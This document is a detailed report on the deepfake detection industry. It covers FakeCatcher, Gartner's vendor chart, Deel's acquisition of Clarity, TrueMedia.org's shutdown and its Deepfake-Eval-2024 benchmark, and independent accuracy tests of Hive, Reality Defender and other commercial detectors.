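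*High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), by Clemens Seibold, Eric Wisotzky and colleagues, also weakened the idea that fakes have no pulse. The researchers made face swaps from videos of people whose heartbeats they had recorded. The fakes showed the pulse of the person in the original video, because the swap carried over small changes in skin color along with the expressions. A detector that only checks for a heartbeat would therefore miss them. The result doesn't refute FakeCatcher, which compares signals across the face, and the researchers suggest that local patterns of blood flow might still give fakes away. But Intel would need to show that its detector still works on these fakes.

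Intel said social media companies, news organizations and nonprofits could use FakeCatcher. The company doesn't seem to have published a price or an accuracy figure for a newer version, named a paying customer or announced a government contract. Intel funded the project itself, without outside investors. FakeCatcher is best thought of as a research project with a good demonstration, and a buyer in 2026 shouldn't assume that anyone is updating it.

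### A ranking and a sale

Many buyers rely on analysts because there is so little comparable evidence on accuracy. In June 2026 the research firm Gartner published a chart of deepfake detection start-ups and put both Reality Defender and GetReal in its "Market Shapers" quadrant. Colman (2026) writes in *Executing deepfake detection in real-world settings* that Reality Defender ranked highest on one axis, potential to execute. GetReal ranked highest on the other, potential for market disruption, and each company has advertised the axis on which it did best.

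The ranking covers scale, readiness to work with other companies' products and potential to disrupt the market. Gartner's *Deepfake Detection Market* lists its analysts' sources as conversations with vendors and customers, user reviews, public and proprietary data, and their own knowledge, but doesn't mention running the detectors on a common set of files. Gartner requires companies that cite the chart to add that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact.

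That makes the chart useful to, for example, a bank that plans to build a detector into its phone system and needs to know whether the vendor will still exist in three years and whether the product works with its other software. But Colman also takes the placement as recognition that his product "verifiably works in the real world better than any solution" making the same claim. Gartner's published method doesn't support that. According to Reality Defender, an earlier Gartner note, from December 2025, called it the front-runner and credited its capital, distribution network and platform. The capital and distribution network come largely from its investors, so the ranking partly reflects the company's funding and may also help it attract more.

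The sale of Clarity, a deepfake detection start-up from Tel Aviv, is another sign of how the market values detection. The payroll and hiring company Deel bought it in August 2026 for a reported $45 million to $50 million in cash and shares. Constantin (2026), in *Deel acquires deepfake-detection startup Clarity as fake hire problem grows*, writes that Clarity was founded at the end of 2022 and became known for authenticating footage from the Israel-Hamas war. Deel was already using Clarity's product internally. It wants to stop people from getting jobs under false identities, and plans to keep checking identities after the video interview, including when new hires receive a laptop or access to company systems.

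The reported price is at most about one and a half times what Reality Defender had raised by 2024. That is respectable for a company less than four years old, but small next to Deel's valuation of more than $17 billion. Deel bought a feature for a product it already sells to more than 40,000 organizations. Reality Defender has to persuade companies like Deel to build its detector into their products instead of buying their own.

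## TrueMedia.org and the independent tests of commercial detectors

TrueMedia.org's free tool sent users' files to detectors from several companies, and its staff then worked out which files were fake. This let TrueMedia.org compare the detectors directly, which Gartner's analysts could not do.

### A free tool that used its rivals' detectors

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had led the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia.org in January 2024 with money from Camp.org, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. TrueMedia.org expected "a tsunami of disinformation" around that year's elections, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Journalists and fact-checkers got access to its detection tool in April, and the general public in September.

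The team had about 15 people, including volunteers and interns, and built six detection models. According to a blog post by Miraflow AI, a company linked to one of the researchers, the team tried the detectors available on the code-sharing site GitHub, picked a few promising ones and trained them further. Other detectors came from partners. GeekWire's *With elections looming TrueMedia releases AI deepfake detector for journalists* lists Hive, Reality Defender, Sensity, AI or Not, OctoAI and Clarity, the start-up that Deel later bought. For each file, the tool combined the models' results by vote, taking into account each model's confidence.

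TrueMedia.org was therefore both a customer and a rival of these companies. A newsroom that could check a clip for free had less reason to pay Hive or Sensity, but the free check could also include a query to their detectors. The terms of the partnerships aren't public. The researchers later mentioned the "high per-query cost" of commercial detectors, so at least some of the companies were probably charging.

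TrueMedia.org's service was free, but each new user added to its costs. In January 2025 the group announced that it was closing, after checking more than 60,000 images, videos and recordings. Etzioni told GeekWire that the cost of maintaining the service was one reason. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but decided that this didn't fit its charter. He also admitted that there were plenty of deepfakes in 2024, "but not quite at the level that we expected".

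Two weeks after the tool went offline, TrueMedia.org released its detectors, web application and bot for checking posts on X as open source (*Open source release*, 2025). The license allows commercial use, so detection companies can also build on the code.

Georgetown University took over the project, with continued support from Camp.org. The McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School* describes a broader project that covers false text as well as deepfakes. GeekWire reported that the tool would be back online in 2025, but in mid-November 2026 TrueMedia was still inviting people to request access to a test version, and Georgetown had no public replacement for the 2024 tool. According to TrueMedia's *How It Works*, this closed beta checks images, audio and the truth of pasted text, and human analysts review files alongside the detectors. It doesn't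 mention video.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

TrueMedia.org's test set has outlasted its service. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the set, which contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers collected files that users had uploaded or linked to, posts on which users had tagged the X bot, and posts that X's Community Notes, a system of corrections written by users, had flagged as possibly manipulated. Somebody had suspected nearly every file, including the real ones, which makes the set harder than a typical laboratory one. The researchers removed images and videos without a photorealistic face, so the set is narrower than its name suggests and would not include, for example, a fake photograph of an explosion with nobody in it.

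Three experienced labelers and four research interns labeled the files. They searched for the original source, consulted fact-checkers such as Snopes, and looked for signs of AI such as mangled fingers or lips that didn't quite match the sound. A file counted as fake if AI had made or altered any part of it. The labelers excluded files they couldn't classify. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, the leader disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of them, depending on the medium, but most disagreements were over whether a file should be labeled "unknown". Direct contradictions between "real" and "fake" never exceeded 2.1%.

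The researchers then tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers: Hive, Reality Defender, Sensity, Pindrop, Hiya, AI or Not and the German research organization Fraunhofer. Six of the models handled video, eight audio and eight images, all in the latest versions available in December 2024. Because of the cost, the researchers ran all 22 on only a sample, then ran the best three for each medium on the full collection.

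| Medium | Rank | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1 | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% |
| Video | 2 | 66% | 0.70 | 78% | 47% |
| Video | 3 | 59% | 0.64 | 59% | 69% |
| Audio | 1 | 89% | 0.93 | 89% | 84% |
| Audio | 2 | 88% | 0.93 | 88% | 80% |
| Audio | 3 | 86% | 0.90 | 83% | 83% |
| Images | 1 | 86% | 0.88 | 97% | 79% |
| Images | 2 | 82% | 0.90 | 99% | 71% |
| Images | 3 | 77% | 0.89 | 98% | 64% |

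In the main part of the paper, the best image result is the 82% model, presumably because it has the highest AUC.

The table has no company names because TrueMedia.org's contracts required the researchers to keep the results anonymous, so readers can't tell where Hive or its rivals ranked in any category. The names would have been most useful to customers choosing a video detector, because accuracy drops from 78% for the first video model to 59% for the third. Calling every video real would have scored 53%.

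The results are anonymous, but none of the 22 models reached 90% accuracy on these files, so in December 2024 Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity all lacked a model that could. Sensity's advertised 98% is hard to reconcile with this unless it comes from much easier material.

Chandra and colleagues also conclude that the commercial models fall short of human forensic analysts, who they think are at least 90% accurate. But they infer that figure from how often the labelers agreed with each other. The labelers could also search the web for the original file, while the detectors had only the file being tested. The comparison is a good reason to employ fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that people are better at recognizing a fake from the file alone.

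The audio scores are probably too high. When the labelers couldn't trace a recording, they labeled it fake only if something about it seemed suspicious and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it as fake. An untraceable fake that fooled the detectors couldn't be labeled fake, so it couldn't lower their scores. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also left out any file that a model failed to process, for example because it was too long or the model couldn't find a face, which inflates the scores of models that reject difficult files.

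### When fakes are rare

The researchers don't publish false positive rates for the commercial models, but their other numbers are enough to estimate them. The image model with 71% recall caught about 858 of the 1,208 fakes, assuming it processed them all. Its precision was 99%, so it also flagged about 9 of the 767 real pictures, a false positive rate of about 1.1%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.7%.

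Suppose a platform runs this model on 100,000 images, of which 100 are fake. The model catches 71 of the fakes, but it also flags 1.1% of the 99,900 real images, or roughly 1,100, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. If a moderator spends a minute on each flagged image, finding the 71 fakes takes almost 20 hours. That is far less time than reviewing all 100,000 images would take, but a platform that automatically deleted every flagged image would remove about 15 real images for every fake.

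The image model with the higher accuracy would be worse for this platform. Its false positive rate, estimated the same way, is about 4%. It would catch eight more fakes but wrongly flag nearly 4,000 real images. Accuracy favors this model because most images in the test set are fake, whereas almost all images on a platform are real.

The example may be somewhat pessimistic. The real images in the test were ones somebody had found suspicious, and ordinary holiday photographs are probably easier to recognize as real. But a platform would need to measure this on its own uploads.

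### How much of the advantage is data?

Open-source detectors did badly on the collection at first. The highest AUC among the single-medium models was 0.63, for video, though most had scored above 0.9 on the academic test sets from their original papers. Chandra and colleagues then retrained these models on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and tested them on the rest. The best video model reached 75% accuracy and the best audio model 86%, each three percentage points behind the best commercial model. The researchers suggest the companies' advantage may come mainly from how they choose their training data.

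Training data probably matters a great deal. Before retraining, two of the open video detection models were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Retraining cut the gap to about 5%.

But the comparison gives the open models an advantage, because they were trained on files from the same websites, year and labelers as the test files, and the commercial models weren't. A commercial detector that does equally well on unfamiliar material may have a strength that this test can't measure. Even after retraining, the open video models were about 35% less accurate when the fake part was something other than a face, such as an altered object or location. The researchers attribute this to the models' design, which is based on the assumption that any manipulation is in the face.

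The image results don't fit the theory well either. One retrained image model reached 63% accuracy by calling every picture fake. Two tables in the paper give different scores for another, 58% and 69%, and even the higher one is well below the commercial models' scores. The researchers think the training set of fewer than 1,200 images was too small, which is plausible but untested.

Miyachi and Uys compared their own BitMind detector with these published results, without running any competitor's product. On images, its lead over the best commercial model's AUC of 0.90 is within the margin of error. On video, they call its lead over the best model's AUC of 0.79 a marginal improvement at most. The BitMind version dates from April 2026, so it had 16 more months of development than the models it was compared with and may not be ahead of what Hive or Reality Defender sells now.

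### Political deepfakes

Few independent tests name the products they cover, and some that do leave out Hive and the competitors discussed here. For example, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six public tools, including FotoForensics and FaceOnLive, but none from these companies.

*Fit for Purpose*, a study by Purdue University researchers, tested Hive and Reality Defender. In September 2025 the researchers ran nine commercial tools on 232 images and three on 173 videos. All the files came from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes that had spread on social media since 2018. Ten hired labelers judged each file, and specialists in political deepfakes then reviewed the uncertain cases.

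Hive's AUC on images was 0.945, close to Reality Defender's 0.958, but their mistakes were very different. The published percentages imply that Reality Defender missed 11 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 32 real images, while Hive missed 37 fakes and wrongly flagged only 1 real image. (The paper's methods section lists 18 real images, but the results only add up with 32.) With so few real images, the difference in false positives could be chance, but the difference in missed fakes is too large for that.

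Hive's accuracy on video was 44.5%, while calling every video fake would have scored about 82%. Judging by the researchers' figures, Hive missed 93 of 141 fakes and wrongly flagged about 3 of 32 real videos, which contradicts their statement that it tends to mistake real videos for fake ones. Hive still had the highest AUC of the three video tools, at 0.780. Its video service returned only a probability, and the researchers chose 0.5 as the threshold for calling a video fake. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes. Reality Defender wasn't among the video tools, so the test doesn't compare the two companies on video.

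The labels may also have worsened both companies' results. The researchers counted Photoshopped pictures, memes and simple edits as fake, even if nobody had used AI to make them. A detector that looks only for AI would be right to give such a picture a low score, but that would count as a miss in the test.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5, had a higher AUC than any of the specialized tools, with 0.966 on images and 0.853 on videos. But well-known political fakes are unusually easy for a chatbot, because its training data may have included coverage of them or it may be able to look them up. On the more obscure images in *VendorBench-100*, an OpenAI model's AUC was only 0.621.

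### VendorBench-100

In that July 2026 test, Deshmukh and colleagues ran the five commercial services on fakes picked to be difficult. Some were almost identical face swaps, some were stills from AI-made videos, and others were real photographs that a phone's AI tools had edited in one small area. Of the 100 images, 78 were also tiny, measuring at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

| Service | AUC | Recall | Real images flagged, out of 21 | Average time per image |
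|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.979 | 98.7% | 3 | 0.2 seconds |
| TruthScan | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0 | 5.3 seconds |
| Hive | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0 | 1.7 seconds |
| Reality Defender | 0.890 | 83.5% | 2 | 21.9 seconds |
| Sightengine | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0 | 1.1 seconds |

Hive and Reality Defender again have nearly equal AUCs but very different recall. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute Hive's low recall to a threshold that is too high for many of these fakes. This result, the Purdue results and the University of Chicago art study, in which Hive mislabeled no human work, suggest that Hive's image detector errs toward calling images real. That suits a platform with millions of genuine uploads, but it is much less suitable for an investigator who already suspects a picture is fake, because a low score from Hive is weak evidence that the picture is real.

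A customer could lower the threshold, but needs a good collection of files already known to be real or fake to choose a new one. A large platform may have such a collection from its moderation work. The Purdue researchers doubt that ordinary users could choose a new threshold themselves, and add that one chosen for this year's fakes may be wrong for next year's.

The exact numbers in the table deserve little weight. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each service only once and describe their test as a way to find weaknesses, not to estimate accuracy in normal use. Even a service that flagged none of the 21 real images could have an underlying false positive rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence. Results can also be very different on easier files. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) mentions another test in which Hive classified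 all 200 images correctly.

Reality Defender's service took 22 seconds per image, which would be slow for anyone who wants to check a picture before it appears on a site, while Hive's took under two seconds. Neither *VendorBench-100* nor the Purdue study included Sensity, GetReal or Intel's FakeCatcher. The only outside test that published results for any of those three by name appears to be the BBC's small trial of FakeCatcher.
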